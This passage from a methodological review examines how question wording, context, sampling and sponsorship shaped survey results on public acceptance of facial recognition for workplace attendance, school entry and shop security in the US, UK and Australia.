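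On this measure, a minority accepted attendance tracking in 2019 and 2021, and a majority did in 2022. Acceptance is still much higher in the theft scenario, but the measure overstates it. Pew's third option there was "it depends", so the calculation leaves out people whose answer depended on the circumstances, some of whom would refuse the cameras as described. Among all respondents, acceptance is nine points higher in the theft scenario than in the 2022 attendance question, instead of thirteen.

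### Why the attendance figure moved

The rise between November 2021 and December 2022 is harder to explain. Support went up by 15 points and opposition fell by 13, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points. The share who were not sure barely changed.

The verb, the type of sample and the base cannot explain the rise, because Pew kept them the same. In both years it used the same panel, put the question to people whether or not they had heard of the technology, and asked whether they would "favor or oppose" it. It also gave the same definition, that facial recognition "can identify someone by scanning their face in photos, videos or in real time".

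The preceding questions changed most. In 2021 Pew followed its definition with a sentence about police looking for suspects and monitoring crowds. It then asked eleven questions on policing, covering false arrests, the surveillance of Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods and whether the police should scan protesters. Some 69% of respondents said that widespread police use would probably or definitely let officers track everyone's location at all times. Pew then asked about employee attendance, in a list that also included shops confirming a cardholder's identity at checkout, apartment buildings recording who comes and goes, and social media sites naming people in photographs.

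In Pew's 2022 survey, the questions about facial recognition followed others about work. Respondents had already considered software that sorts job applications, decides whom to hire and evaluates staff, and had judged six ways of monitoring workers with artificial intelligence. Pew then introduced facial recognition without mentioning the police and asked how much people had heard about employers' use of it. The item on attendance appeared in a list with items on tracking breaks and analyzing facial expressions.

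In both lists, the neighbouring items would push answers in the direction that the results went. Recording who turned up looks modest next to software that reads workers' faces, but it looks like something a company does for its own convenience next to safer card payments and a secure front door, which protect the person whose face is scanned. The phrase could also describe either a time clock by the door or cameras that follow people around. The workplace setting may have suggested the time clock, and the 2021 questions about policing may have suggested the cameras.

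Worry alone is a poor explanation, because Pew's 2022 survey also raised worries before it asked about facial recognition. By then, 81% of respondents had said that workers would probably or definitely feel "inappropriately watched" if employers used artificial intelligence to collect information on how they do their jobs.

Pew also changed the grammar slightly. The 2021 item began with "Companies", while in 2022 Pew named the operator in the question instead, asking about "employers' use". "Employers" may remind respondents of someone they have worked for, but a single word seems unlikely to account for a 15-point difference.

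Opinion may also really have changed in those thirteen months. Attitudes to biometrics, measurements of the body that can identify a person, do sometimes change a lot. In Australia, comfort with using biometrics on personal devices, for example to unlock a phone, rose from 39% in 2020 to 55% in 2023, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator. But that 16-point rise took three years and was for something people do every day by choice. An equal rise for employers' attendance systems in a third of the time would be surprising, especially as the figure for those systems had been flat or falling since 2019.

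Pew does not present the three results as a trend. Its toplines give earlier figures beside repeated questions, such as whether technology has had a mostly positive effect on society, but the two later toplines give none for attendance. The change of context is probably the main cause of the rise, but the published figures are not enough to prove it because the context and the date changed together.

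Pew randomised the order of the items within each list, so about a third of the 2022 respondents saw attendance before the other two uses. Its raw data could show whether support for the attendance use was lower among them than among people who had just read about facial expressions, which would mean the neighbouring items affected the answers. The data could not show the effect of the longer run of questions, because everybody in a given year went through the same one.

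The change from 2019 to 2021 is harder to explain because Pew altered almost everything except the phrase and the panel. It replaced "acceptable" with "favor", which sets a higher bar and should have lowered the figure. It also added questions about policing, and more than two years had passed. Yet acceptance moved by only about four points when the percentages are calculated on the same base, so either each change had little effect or some of them cancelled out.

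### The opt-in replication

Katsanis and colleagues come closest to testing how the sample affects answers. They kept Pew's 2019 wording and answer options but drew respondents from a different source, the survey company Qualtrics, with quotas for age, gender, region and ethnic background. Fieldwork ran from 24 November to 14 December 2020.

According to the article's text, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" reached a majority for attendance, and about a quarter of respondents were not sure about each of the eight situations. Acceptance for attendance was therefore somewhere between 25% and 50%, a range that includes every figure Pew obtained.

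Two other questions borrowed from Pew allow a closer comparison. In the panel, 54.4% said it was acceptable for police to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces, compared with 68% of the people Pew asked in 2019. Another 52.0% said it was unacceptable for advertisers to use it to see how people respond to displays, compared with 63% in Pew's survey. Both results are closer to 50% than Pew's, and more people were unsure. Katsanis and colleagues warn that volunteers for online panels may worry less about privacy, which could explain why fewer of them objected to advertisers' use but not why fewer accepted police use.

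Part of the difference arises because Pew's higher figures leave out people who had never heard of facial recognition. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd, which took place between the two surveys, may also explain some of it. The researchers note that people took about ten minutes on average to complete the survey, and suggest that the answers are quick reactions. People who answer quickly and have no strong view would probably choose "not sure" more often.

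### Attendance, breaks and facial expressions

The three uses in Pew's 2022 list show what people object to better than any comparison between years. The same 11,004 people judged all three in the same week with the same answer options, and Pew shuffled the order, so only the phrase describing the use varied. Support was 45% for tracking attendance, 25% for tracking breaks and 9% for analysing expressions. The 36-point gap between the highest and lowest is more than twice the rise between 2021 and 2022.

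The same software can track attendance and breaks. Whether the camera is at the entrance or the canteen door, the software matches a face and records a time. The 20-point gap between the two uses must therefore come from what the employer wants to know. Most jobs already involve some record of who came to work, but counting breaks means watching what people do between arriving and leaving, and it suggests that the employer is looking for something to punish.

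Expression analysis differs from the other uses in both what the software does and its purpose, so either could explain the drop to 9%. Many people doubt that it works. Later in the same survey, 73% expected employers' facial recognition to misinterpret workers' expressions, including 30% who were certain it would, and 53% expected it to mistake one worker for another. These questions came after the list, so they could not have lowered support for any of the uses.

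Pew's questions about artificial intelligence in the same survey show how much the words "facial recognition" themselves put people off. None of these six items mentions faces:

- monitoring how employees drive on company trips: 43% in favour, 34% opposed
- analysing how shop staff interact with customers: 34% and 37%
- evaluating how well people do their jobs: 31% and 39%
- recording exactly what people do on their work computers: 27% and 51%
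- keeping track of when office workers are at their desks: 20% and 56%
- tracking workers' movements while they work: 15% and 61%

Attendance tracking by facial recognition, at 45% to 35%, did about as well as the most popular of these and far better than desk monitoring, which could collect much the same information. Respondents seem to have reacted mainly to how closely the employer would track people during the day. Mentioning facial recognition does not lower support much when it is used only to record arrivals.

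Adults who work for pay opposed all three uses at higher rates than those who do not, so a survey of workers alone would probably have found less support.

### Fingerprint time clocks

Katsanis and colleagues also asked how comfortable people were with employers using fingerprint scans instead of timecards to record when staff check in and out. Of the 2,038 respondents, 60.3% were comfortable, which is higher than any figure for attendance tracking by face.

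The answer scale accounts for some of this. It ran from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 6 (very comfortable), and the researchers counted 4, 5 and 6 as comfortable. It had no midpoint or "not sure" option, so everyone had to lean one way. On the attendance question about facial recognition, a quarter of the same sample had not taken a side. If they had been made to choose, between 37% and 62% of the sample would have accepted the practice, depending on how they split, and the fingerprint figure lies inside that range.

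The wording also helped, because it named the device, the moment of use and the familiar thing the scan would replace. Nobody could mistake it for a camera in the corridor. A worker also has to put a finger on a reader, which makes it hard to record someone without their knowledge.

People also seem less bothered by fingerprint scanning than by facial recognition. In the survey's cleanest comparison, 67.1% were comfortable unlocking a smartphone with a fingerprint instead of a passcode, and 59.3% were comfortable doing so with facial recognition. The situation and the scale were the same, so the gap of about eight points can be attributed to using a face rather than a fingerprint. If the same gap applied to time clocks, around 52% would be comfortable clocking in by face. The real figure could be lower, because a time clock, unlike a phone, doesn't belong to the person using it. On the same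 scale, only about 39% were comfortable with a coffee shop using facial recognition in place of loyalty cards.

### Australian surveys from 2024 to 2026

Support was much lower in the 2024 Australian survey, though accounts of its workplace question differ slightly. Monash University describes the question as being about tracking "the location and productivity of workers" and reports 16% support. Andrejevic, who led the study, mentions only location and says 60% did not support it. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, refers to employers monitoring productivity and reports 16.4% support. These accounts probably describe the same question. If they do, and if the 60% were all opposed, about a quarter of respondents took neither side, and 21% of the rest were in favour.

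More Australians supported facial recognition overall (43.5%) than opposed it (30.8%), according to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops*, and 57% supported it for access to government services. The researchers' report, as quoted in *Information Age*, found less support the more directly the technology seemed to affect respondents. That fits the workplace result but not the one on government services, where people would be scanning their own faces. Andrejevic also observed that people did not want the technology used for commercial benefit, which fits both results.

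The better match for this 16% in Pew's data is a question about using artificial intelligence to track workers' movements, which 15% of Americans favoured and 61% opposed. Those figures are nearly the same as the Australian ones, although the Pew question was asked in a different year, used a different verb and did not mention faces. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that Australians and Americans have similar views on tracking people at work. Comparing the 16% with Pew's 45% instead would suggest that Australians are far stricter.

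Newer surveys ask about monitoring more broadly. Unions NSW's *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,507 workers in New South Wales in mid-January 2026, in which 69% supported tougher regulation of workplace artificial intelligence. The description of that regulation combined consultation, limits on invasive surveillance, openness about algorithms and employers' accountability, so a worker who cared about only one of these could easily have agreed to the whole package.

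A poll for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, separates purposes more usefully. Farthing, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance Creep*, a report from a university institute that wants tighter law on the subject, give these shares of workers who found monitoring acceptable:

- to protect company property: 69%
- for health and safety: 68%
- for training: 65%
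- to track productivity: 44%
- to observe and manage behaviour: 39%

The poll, which had a little over 2,000 respondents, is probably the online survey of 2,010 adults that Talbot Mills Research (2026) carried out from 20 to 28 January. Acceptance is 25 points higher for protecting property than for productivity, which fits the comments on the theft scenario.

Respondents were also asked about particular tools, and 70% were worried about emotion recognition, 71% about location tracking and 48% about automated timesheets. Pew's respondents also viewed reading expressions less favourably than recording attendance. This poll has no separate figure for facial recognition, so a person thinking about timesheets may have had in mind a face scanner, a swipe card or an app. Asked to choose between two statements, 52% called technological surveillance of workers a fundamental breach of trust and privacy,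 and 38% said employers were within their rights to monitor performance. The first statement is about surveillance and the second about performance, so someone could reasonably agree with both.

The most recent figure relevant to face scanning comes from the privacy regulator, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,504 adults from 16 to 30 March 2026 (OAIC, 2026). In that survey, 39% were comfortable with biometric verification in work or study settings, down from 45% in 2023. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Over the same three years, the share uncomfortable with biometric analysis of emotions rose from 51% to 58%.

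People usually mind verification less than identification, but only 39% were comfortable with it in workplaces and schools, compared with 65% at passport control and 55% for everyday banking. The question covers fingerprints as well as faces and groups employees with students, so the 39% could combine quite different views of the office and the classroom.

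## Surveys about facial recognition in schools

Several polls have asked about schools separately from workplaces, and their results seem to contradict each other because they asked about different uses of facial recognition. In the UK in 2019, 67% of people were uncomfortable with schools using it to take the register and read pupils' expressions. In the United States in 2022, 72% were comfortable with cameras checking faces at high school entrances to keep strangers out.

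### One score for two uses

The British figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019). The institute is an independent body that researches the social effects of data and artificial intelligence. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,109 people aged 16 and over online between 12 and 16 July 2019, and weighted the results by gender, age, region and social grade.

The British respondents first read a description of facial recognition that covered matching a face against a database, then mentioned other types that estimate age or track emotions. Pew's definition in its later American surveys covered only identifying people. The British respondents therefore already had emotion tracking in mind when they reached the questions about schools.

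In the schools scenario, cameras would replace the roll call by registering pupils as present in the school and in classrooms, and would also monitor pupils' facial expressions and behaviour. YouGov then asked how comfortable people were with schools using the technology "in this way", on a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 10 (very comfortable). Respondents gave one score for both uses, even if they liked the automatic register and disliked the monitoring.

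The institute counted scores of 1 to 5 as uncomfortable and 6 to 10 as comfortable. But 5 looks like the middle of a ten-point scale, so some people with no strong feelings probably chose it and were counted in the 67% who were uncomfortable. The institute's report doesn't break down the results by score, so the size of this group is unclear.

At most a third of respondents were comfortable with the scenario, and the true figure is probably about 29%. On a similar question about the police, 1,180 people gave a low score and 2,757 a high one, so the other 172 (4%) gave no score. If a similar share gave no score on the schools question, subtracting them from the third leaves about 29%.

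The other scenarios suggest that expression monitoring may not be the only reason for the discomfort. In the public transport scenario, cameras would identify passengers and charge them for their journeys without reading their moods, yet 61% were uncomfortable, only six points below the figure for schools. Discomfort was much lower for police use (29%) and higher for recruitment (76%) and tracking shoppers (77%). Of the people uncomfortable with the schools scenario, 64% gave the normalisation of surveillance as a reason, an objection that could apply to taking attendance as well as to monitoring expressions.

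YouGov also asked people to tick the purposes they would permit facial recognition for, assuming appropriate safeguards. Only 6% ticked monitoring pupils' expressions and behaviour in schools, compared with 70% for police criminal investigations, 54% for unlocking phones and 50% for replacing passports at airports. If about 29% were comfortable with the combined scenario, at least 23% of the sample were comfortable with it but did not tick expression monitoring. Some of them presumably had the register in mind. Others may have skipped the box, since a blank can mean opposition, indifference or haste. The report gives no figure for a register on its own.

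### Selling, limiting and outlawing

The survey also included three statements about what companies and the government should do about schools, and agreement depended heavily on the proposal.

| Who would act | Proposal | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Promise not to sell facial recognition to schools "for now", so that the public can be consulted | 70% |
| Government | Restrict schools to specific uses of biometric technology, for example ones that do not involve monitoring behaviour or emotions | 68% |
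| Government | Outlaw facial recognition in schools altogether | 40% |

The 70% figure measures support for a pause on sales to allow consultation, not for a ban. Someone who likes the idea of cameras in schools could still want a consultation first. The second statement gives emotion monitoring, the least popular function, as its example of what the limits would exclude, so someone who objects to that could agree with the statement and still be happy with a face-scanning register. It also refers to biometric technology in general, which includes fingerprint readers.

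Only the third statement has no condition. Forty percent agreed with it, 30% disagreed, and 30% had no clear view. Since 67% were uncomfortable with the scenario, at least 27% of the sample were uncomfortable but did not agree with outlawing the technology. They may have wanted limits instead, or preferred to leave the decision to schools.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release conflates discomfort with opposition. It reports that a majority are "opposed" to facial recognition in schools and cites the 67% figure, which came from a question about comfort. The question closest to outright opposition was about a ban, which 40% supported.

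Respondents were stricter with schools than with the police. Half agreed that companies should stop selling facial recognition to the police for now, 20 points fewer than agreed with an otherwise identical statement about schools. The difference suggests that people wanted more protection for pupils than for the public, but they had also just read about schools monitoring children's expressions, and the police scenarios contained nothing comparable. Most respondents (65%) disagreed with outlawing police use altogether.

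### How a citation lost the question

In its review of earlier polls, *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that support was higher for police use (70%) than for use in airports (50%), supermarkets (7%), schools (6%) "and at work (4%)". It takes the 6% and 4% figures from the British survey but omits the specific uses they describe.

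Ritchie and colleagues copied the percentages correctly, but they kept only the places from the chart's labels, "In schools" and "At work", and dropped the activities and the condition about safeguards. In the institute's chart, the 6% is for monitoring pupils' expressions and behaviour, and the 4% is for monitoring the personality traits and mood of candidates when hiring. The police figure also lacks its activity. The 70% was for criminal investigations, while 49% would permit the technology in day-to-day policing.

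The change matters most for the workplace figure of 4%, because the scenario was about assessing candidates from videos they had submitted, not about cameras that watch employees. Treating the 4% as support for facial recognition at work would make the British seem far more opposed to it than the Americans Pew surveyed in 2022, 45% of whom favoured using it for attendance. A better comparison is Pew's question about analysing employees' expressions, which 9% favoured. Pew's wording and answer options were different, but both surveys found very little support for assessing people from their faces.

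Someone who takes the 6% from the article could also conclude that 94% of the British public rejects any facial recognition in schools. The mistake hardly weakens the argument of Ritchie and colleagues, who mention the figures as background to a study of criminal justice and rightly conclude that support depends on who uses the technology and why.

### Checking faces at the school entrance

The American result comes from Kugler's October 2022 survey of 958 adults. The survey company Dynata recruited them from its panel, with quotas for age, sex, region, education, race and ethnicity. They said whether they were very uncomfortable, somewhat uncomfortable, somewhat comfortable or very comfortable with each of fifteen government uses of facial recognition, with no neutral option. The uses appeared one at a time in random order.

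*What Does the Public Think About Government Use of Facial Recognition?* (Kugler, 2024) includes one scenario about schools. Cameras at each entrance of a public high school compare people's faces with a list of approved students, faculty and staff, and a security guard stops anyone who does not match. Of the respondents, 72.2% were comfortable with this and 27.8% were uncomfortable. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points, but these respondents came from an opt-in panel.

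This use is identification, because the cameras compare each face with the whole list, although Kugler describes it as verifying identities. If the software failed to recognise 1% of pupils each morning in a school of 1,400, the guard would stop 14 pupils who belonged there. If it wrongly matched two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, a stranger would have about a 13% chance of matching someone on the list and walking in. Respondents in this survey read nothing about either kind of mistake. In a later experiment, Kugler found that negative information about accuracy reduced comfort only slightly.

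After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in Texas in 2018, the district bought cameras that searched for people it had banned. The police stored photographs of those people, the software compared every passing face with them, and an officer checked any alert, according to Tamez-Robledo's *Does Facial Recognition Belong in Schools?* (2024). A system like this can work without enrolling any pupils, whereas the one in Kugler's scenario needs a stored face for every pupil and member of staff. Kugler's respondents accepted that design even though it requires storing more people's faces, so many of them would probably accept a list of banned people too. He did not ask them about such a list.

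Respondents were about as comfortable with facial recognition at the school entrance as with passport checks at customs (77.8%) and scanning airports for known threats (77.6%). Fewer were comfortable with its use to check in patients at a public hospital (58.7%), and majorities were uncomfortable with identifying people at a free show in a park or at a political rally. Kugler argues that people accept facial recognition in places that already control who comes in. He would allow public schools to scan for security risks, but only for people who may be a threat to that school. That condition matters because cameras that match everyone at the door could also record attendance automatically, and respondents were not told whether the school would keep the records.

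Support for the school cameras might have been lower if Kugler had offered an alternative, such as a guard checking identity cards. Although 58.7% of respondents were comfortable with a hospital checking in patients by face, only about a third chose this for themselves when they could give their details to a receptionist instead.

### What parents, pupils and teachers answered

Most of the people in these two surveys would never have to walk past the cameras. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties, has surveyed students, parents and teachers, who might. In its December 2023 results, as reported in Biometric Update's *As US schools rush into facial recognition, parents and students remain concerned*, 55% of students and 58% of parents were concerned about schools using facial recognition cameras to check who enters a building.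 Among teachers, 33% said their school or district used them.

CDT surveyed 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12 and 1,029 students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2023 (*Off Task*, 2023), using quotas and weights to match the national population. It surveyed 1,005 teachers at the same time, but seems to have surveyed teachers again that November and December, and the 33% for teachers could come from either survey. The three-point difference between parents and students could be due to chance.

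In the same results, tracking students' location through phones, laptops or digital hall passes caused more concern than facial recognition, worrying 74% of students and 71% of parents. Cameras that notice unusual movements concerned 56% of students and 60% of parents, almost the same as facial recognition. People were therefore more worried about a school following pupils through the day than about it checking who came in. Pew found a similar pattern when it asked Americans about attendance and desk monitoring at work.

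CDT surveyed parents again in June to August 2024, and 47% were concerned, down 11 points from the year before (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025, *Out of Step*). With about a thousand parents in each survey, that fall is more than twice what chance would usually produce. But the 2024 question was worded differently. It described cameras that check who has entered a building and "identify irregular movements, etc.", combining two uses that CDT had listed separately in 2023.

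The change in wording is unlikely to explain the fall, since adding a second worrying use should have raised concern. A better explanation is that parents became less worried about school data in general. The slides for CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) show that concern about the privacy and security of their children's school data dropped from 73% to 60% over the same year. It had been 61% in 2022, so concern seems to have been unusually high in 2023, and the often-quoted 58% for cameras was probably higher than it would have been a year earlier or later.

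According to the slides, CDT introduced the list as ways to "keep students safe" and asked how concerned parents were "when it comes to your child and your child's school". The 47% combines parents who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

Concern was higher among Hispanic parents (56%) than among white parents (43%). Among Black parents it was 50%, but only 126 of them took part, too few to show whether they really differed from white parents. Of the teachers surveyed, 31% reported that their school used facial recognition cameras, almost the same share as in 2023. Teachers may not know whether their school's cameras can match faces, so this figure is a rough estimate of how common the systems are.

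The 2024 survey also asked parents whether they would opt out of certain uses of artificial intelligence. If it collected biometric information, such as a fingerprint or face scan, to confirm their child's identity, 53% would opt out and 35% would not. If it were used for safety purposes, such as detecting weapons or monitoring online accounts for threats, 42% would opt out and 45% would not. The purpose may explain part of the 11-point difference, since confirming an identity sounds like a convenience for the school. However, the first item was also the only one that involved the child's body.

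The combined item from 2024 makes it harder to know what worried parents. Companies sell schools facial recognition alongside software that is supposed to detect guns, fights and medical emergencies, and parents may not distinguish between them. Education Week (2026) mentions that an AI system at a Maryland school reportedly mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm, and the student ended up in handcuffs. A parent who had read about this might well be concerned about "cameras" without objecting to face matching.

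Newer polls mostly cover other topics. CDT surveyed 1,018 parents, 1,030 students and 806 teachers for the 2024–25 school year, but *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) has no chapter on cameras and concentrates on classroom AI, chatbots and deepfakes. The 47% is therefore probably the latest figure in the series. The National Parents Union (2026) polled 1,527 parents of public school pupils between 28 May and 1 June 2026 and did not ask about facial recognition. It found that 87% wanted schools to tell parents if they shared a child's information or assignments with AI. That would presumably include a camera system that stores pupils' faces, but respondents were more likely to be thinking of homework.

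Surveys outside the UK and the United States are scarce. The closest figure comes from the Australian privacy regulator, which reported in 2026 that 39% of respondents were comfortable with biometric verification. That figure does not separate schools from workplaces.

The polls also provide little information about pupils' reasons. The pupils Tamez-Robledo describes mostly worried about what schools would do with the cameras after installing them. Jia, a 17-year-old in New York, where the state banned the technology in schools in 2023, thought heavy surveillance made students feel less able to express themselves. She had also met students who said the software had misidentified them and they had been sent to the principal's office. A campaigner described students wondering whether a future employer could see footage of them looking bored in class. Jia had joined protests against the technology,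 so her views may not be typical. Still, a survey question about checking who enters a building leaves out these worries.

### How much the purpose explains

The main results are easier to compare side by side.

| Survey | Fielded | Who answered | Use they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | July 2019 | 4,109 people in the UK | Register plus monitoring of expressions and behaviour | 67% uncomfortable |
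| Same survey | July 2019 | Same people | Monitoring of expressions and behaviour, with safeguards | 6% would permit it |
| Kugler | October 2022 | 958 American adults | Comparing everyone at the entrance with an approved list | 72% comfortable |
| Biometric Update, reporting CDT | June to August 2023 | 1,018 American parents | Checking who enters | 58% concerned |
| Same survey | June to August 2023 | 1,029 American students | Checking who enters | 55% concerned |
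| Laird and colleagues | June to August 2024 | 1,028 American parents | Checking who has entered, spotting irregular movements | 47% concerned |

Comfort was about 29% in the British survey and 72% in Kugler's, a gap of 43 points. The purpose of facial recognition can produce differences almost that large within a single survey. With the country, date and answer options unchanged, Pew's respondents favoured using it for attendance over expression analysis by 36 points, and Kugler's favoured using it at the school entrance over using it at the show in the park by 35.

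The questions about the police offer a rough check on how much the country and the scale matter. In the British survey, 67% were comfortable with police scenarios that covered both identifying suspects in footage from crime scenes and day-to-day policing at events such as football matches. Kugler asked about similar uses separately and found 78% comfortable with identifying a homicide suspect and 54% with searching a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants. The British figure is about halfway between these two. If Britons were much stricter in general, or if a ten-point scale produced much lower comfort than a four-point one, the British figure should have been lower.

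This check has a weakness, because people may view police use of facial recognition differently from other uses. In a survey of more than 3,000 people, Ritchie and colleagues found that Americans trusted the police with facial recognition less than people in the UK and Australia did, but were more accepting of its use by private companies and for tracking citizens. Americans and Britons could therefore give similar answers about the police and still disagree about schools. Americans also have more reason to want secure school entrances, because school shootings are far more common in the US than in the UK. A British survey using Kugler's scenario might find less support because respondents saw less need for the technology.

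Question type has a large effect even when the purpose stays the same. Kugler's scenario and CDT's 2023 question were both about checking who enters an American school, and the surveys were less than a year apart. In Kugler's survey 72% were comfortable, while in CDT's 58% of parents were concerned. If parents felt the same as other adults, at least 30% would have to be both comfortable and concerned, which is quite possible because a parent can accept a camera and still worry about it. Parents may also be more cautious than other adults, and CDT's question did not mention an approved list or a guard who would check before anything happened.

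Differences in purpose therefore probably explain most of the gap between the British and American results, but these surveys can't show exactly how much. Monitoring expressions is clearly unpopular, and most Americans accept checks at the entrance. The uncertainty is greatest for taking the register by face, because none of these surveys has a separate figure for it in schools. Responses to the most similar uses were mixed, with 59% of Americans comfortable with checking in hospital patients by face and 61% of Britons uncomfortable with using facial recognition to charge train and bus passengers.

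The cameras' location may matter as much as what they do. Kugler's cameras were at the entrance, while the British scenario also put them in classrooms. According to Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, teachers, guardians and students broadly agree that cameras should be kept out of classrooms. A register that worked only at the front door might be considerably more acceptable than one that scanned the class at the start of every lesson, even though both would record the same pupils as present.

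## Tests of how wording changes the answers

Comparing two polls cannot isolate the effect of wording because too much else differs between them, as with the British and American school surveys. Even when a pollster uses the same phrase, panel and answer options, the polls still differ in their dates and surrounding questions. Pew's figure for attendance tracking rose 15 points between two such polls.

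Split-ballot experiments avoid this problem because randomly assigned groups answer the different versions in the same week, after the same earlier questions.

Many studies use a weaker design where the same people judge several versions in turn. This rules out differences between groups, but people can see what has changed. Some will adjust their answers because they think they are expected to, and others will repeat their first answer to be consistent. Shuffling the order spreads these effects evenly across the versions but does not remove them.

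### Naming what limits would cost

Over four days in December 2018, the Center for Data Innovation, an American research institute, used the polling service Google Surveys to put ten statements to 3,151 adult internet users. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a neutral midpoint. Seven statements said that the government should "strictly limit" surveillance cameras or facial recognition, and five of these also named something people would lose as a result. *Survey* (Castro, 2019) gives the full wording and results.

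| The government should strictly limit... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Cameras, even if shops can't use them against shoplifting | 18% | 23% | 59% |
| Cameras, even at the expense of public safety | 18% | 24% | 59% |
| Facial recognition | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Facial recognition, even if shops can't use it against shoplifting | 24% | 27% | 49% |
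| Facial recognition, even if airports can't use it to speed up security | 20% | 26% | 54% |
| Facial recognition, even at the expense of public safety | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Support for limits on facial recognition was lower in every version that mentioned a drawback of those limits. But Castro reports no random assignment and gives one sample size and one breakdown by age, gender and region for all ten statements, so every respondent probably answered all ten, perhaps in the order they appear in the table.

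That order could explain why mentioning the loss of a tool against shoplifting halved support for limits on cameras but lowered support for limits on facial recognition by only two points. If people answered in the printed order, they read two statements about shoplifting and public safety just before the plain statement on facial recognition. The 26% would then already include some of the effect of mentioning drawbacks, and the drops measured from it would be too small. Another explanation is that people think shops can catch thieves with ordinary cameras, so losing facial recognition matters less to them. Randomly assigning people to separate versions would have shown which explanation was right.

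The two-point drop may also be due to chance. People aged 18 to 24 made up 3.4% of the sample but 12.6% of the target population, so the weighting counted each of their answers nearly four times. The weights for age, gender and region together imply a design effect of about 1.4. With that design effect, two separate samples of this size would have to differ by about 2.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, though the threshold is probably lower if the same people answered both statements. The drops of six and eight points for airports and public safety are too large to be due to chance.

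Each trade-off in the wording describes only what people lose if the government limits the technology, not what they might lose if it doesn't, such as being wrongly accused of theft or having their movements recorded. The phrase "even if it comes at the expense of public safety" also makes it a premise of the question that limits would reduce safety, and respondents who doubt this have no way to say so.

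The word "strictly" also matters because the American poll offered no option between strict limits and none. Someone who wants moderate rules could reasonably disagree with all seven statements, yet the headline says that few Americans want the government to "limit" facial recognition. In the British survey on schools, which asked about different degrees of restriction, agreement ranged from 40% for outlawing the technology to 68% for restricting it to specific uses.

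In the October 2022 survey that included the school entrance, Kugler also tested whether mentioning a wait changed the answers. Respondents imagined returning to the United States through an airport and chose between a terminal that would match their face to their passport and an officer who would do the same by eye. Kugler told a randomly chosen half that the queue for the officer would take 25 minutes and the other half that there was no queue. Three-quarters of those told about the wait chose the terminal, compared with about half of the others. The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 24 percentage points.

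That is four times the effect of the airport trade-off in the earlier poll, where support for limits was six points lower than for the plain statement. One likely reason is that a 25-minute queue is a specific inconvenience to the person answering, while slower security lines are a vague inconvenience to travellers in general. Choosing a queue for oneself is also easier than judging a government policy. About a quarter of respondents refused the face scan even when refusing would mean a 25-minute wait. Kugler suspects that some of them overstated how much trouble they would take to protect their privacy.

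No published experiment appears to have tested whether people answer questions about facial recognition in workplaces or schools differently when told a drawback of going without it. Such an experiment could tell half of a sample of employees that, without a face-scanning time clock, they would have to queue for ten minutes to sign in.

### Sponsors and the costs they choose

The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with ITIF, the think tank that opposes broad restrictions on facial recognition. Google donated the use of its survey platform but, according to Castro, had no part in writing the questions or in the findings. A sponsor can influence a result by choosing which consequences the questions mention. An organisation campaigning for limits could have used the same ten statements with false arrests in place of shoplifting. Castro published every question and answer option, so readers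 can see which consequences the survey mentioned.

People tend to agree with poll statements regardless of their content. Agreeing here meant wanting strict limits, so this tendency would have raised support for them, against the Center's interest. On the three statements about the police, described below, it would have raised support for using the technology.

The Australian Retail Council, whose members want to use facial recognition in shops, commissioned a poll of more than 2,000 voters from the research company RedBridge. According to Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition* (2026), more than 80% supported using facial recognition in shops to identify people who had physically assaulted staff or threatened them with a weapon. Three-quarters supported identifying repeat serious offenders, and 72% supported identifying people who had been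 subject to intervention orders, which restrict contact with someone at risk.

All of those questions describe the person the camera is looking for. To find that person, the software has to scan the face of everyone who comes in, including staff. As reported, the questions leave out these other people, what happens to their data and how often the software would pick out the wrong person. The poll also came out weeks after a ruling on the hardware chain Bunnings, which had used facial recognition against theft, so the sponsor had an immediate interest in the answer.

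In 2024 the same outlet had reported that a university survey found Australians did not support facial recognition in shops. The two findings need not conflict, because one survey asked about shops in general and the other about violent offenders. But the polls also differ in year, sponsor and sample, and neither assigned wordings at random, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of how much the wording alone matters.

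Describing an offender seems to raise support regardless of who pays for the survey. In an earlier, independent survey of Americans, Kugler found that 58.9% were comfortable with a shop using facial recognition to detect known shoplifters and 25.8% with a shop using it for targeted advertising. The operator was a shop in both cases, so the 33-point gap comes mostly from the purpose. The retail council's poll probably measured a real willingness to help threatened workers, but it is poor evidence of whether those workers would accept the cameras for attendance or performance.

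### Telling people how accurate the software is

The last three statements in the Center for Data Innovation poll were that police should be allowed to use facial recognition to help find suspects if the software was correct 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. Agreement rose from 39% to 47% to 59%, and disagreement fell from 32% to 25% to 16%.

This looks like strong evidence that accuracy matters, but the order of the statements may have contributed, because respondents saw the software improve while everything else stayed the same and could infer that their answers should improve too. The figures are also ambiguous. "Correct 80% of the time" could mean that the software misses one suspect in five or that one in five of the people it names is innocent. According to figures cited in *A First Look into Users' Perceptions of Facial Recognition* (Seng, Al-Ameen and Wright, 2021), the failure rate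 of facial recognition had fallen to 0.2% by 2018, so an error rate of 20% would have described a very poor system.

Even if the software were perfect, 41% of respondents did not agree that police should be allowed to use it, so their objections, or their lack of a view, must have had causes other than flaws in the software.

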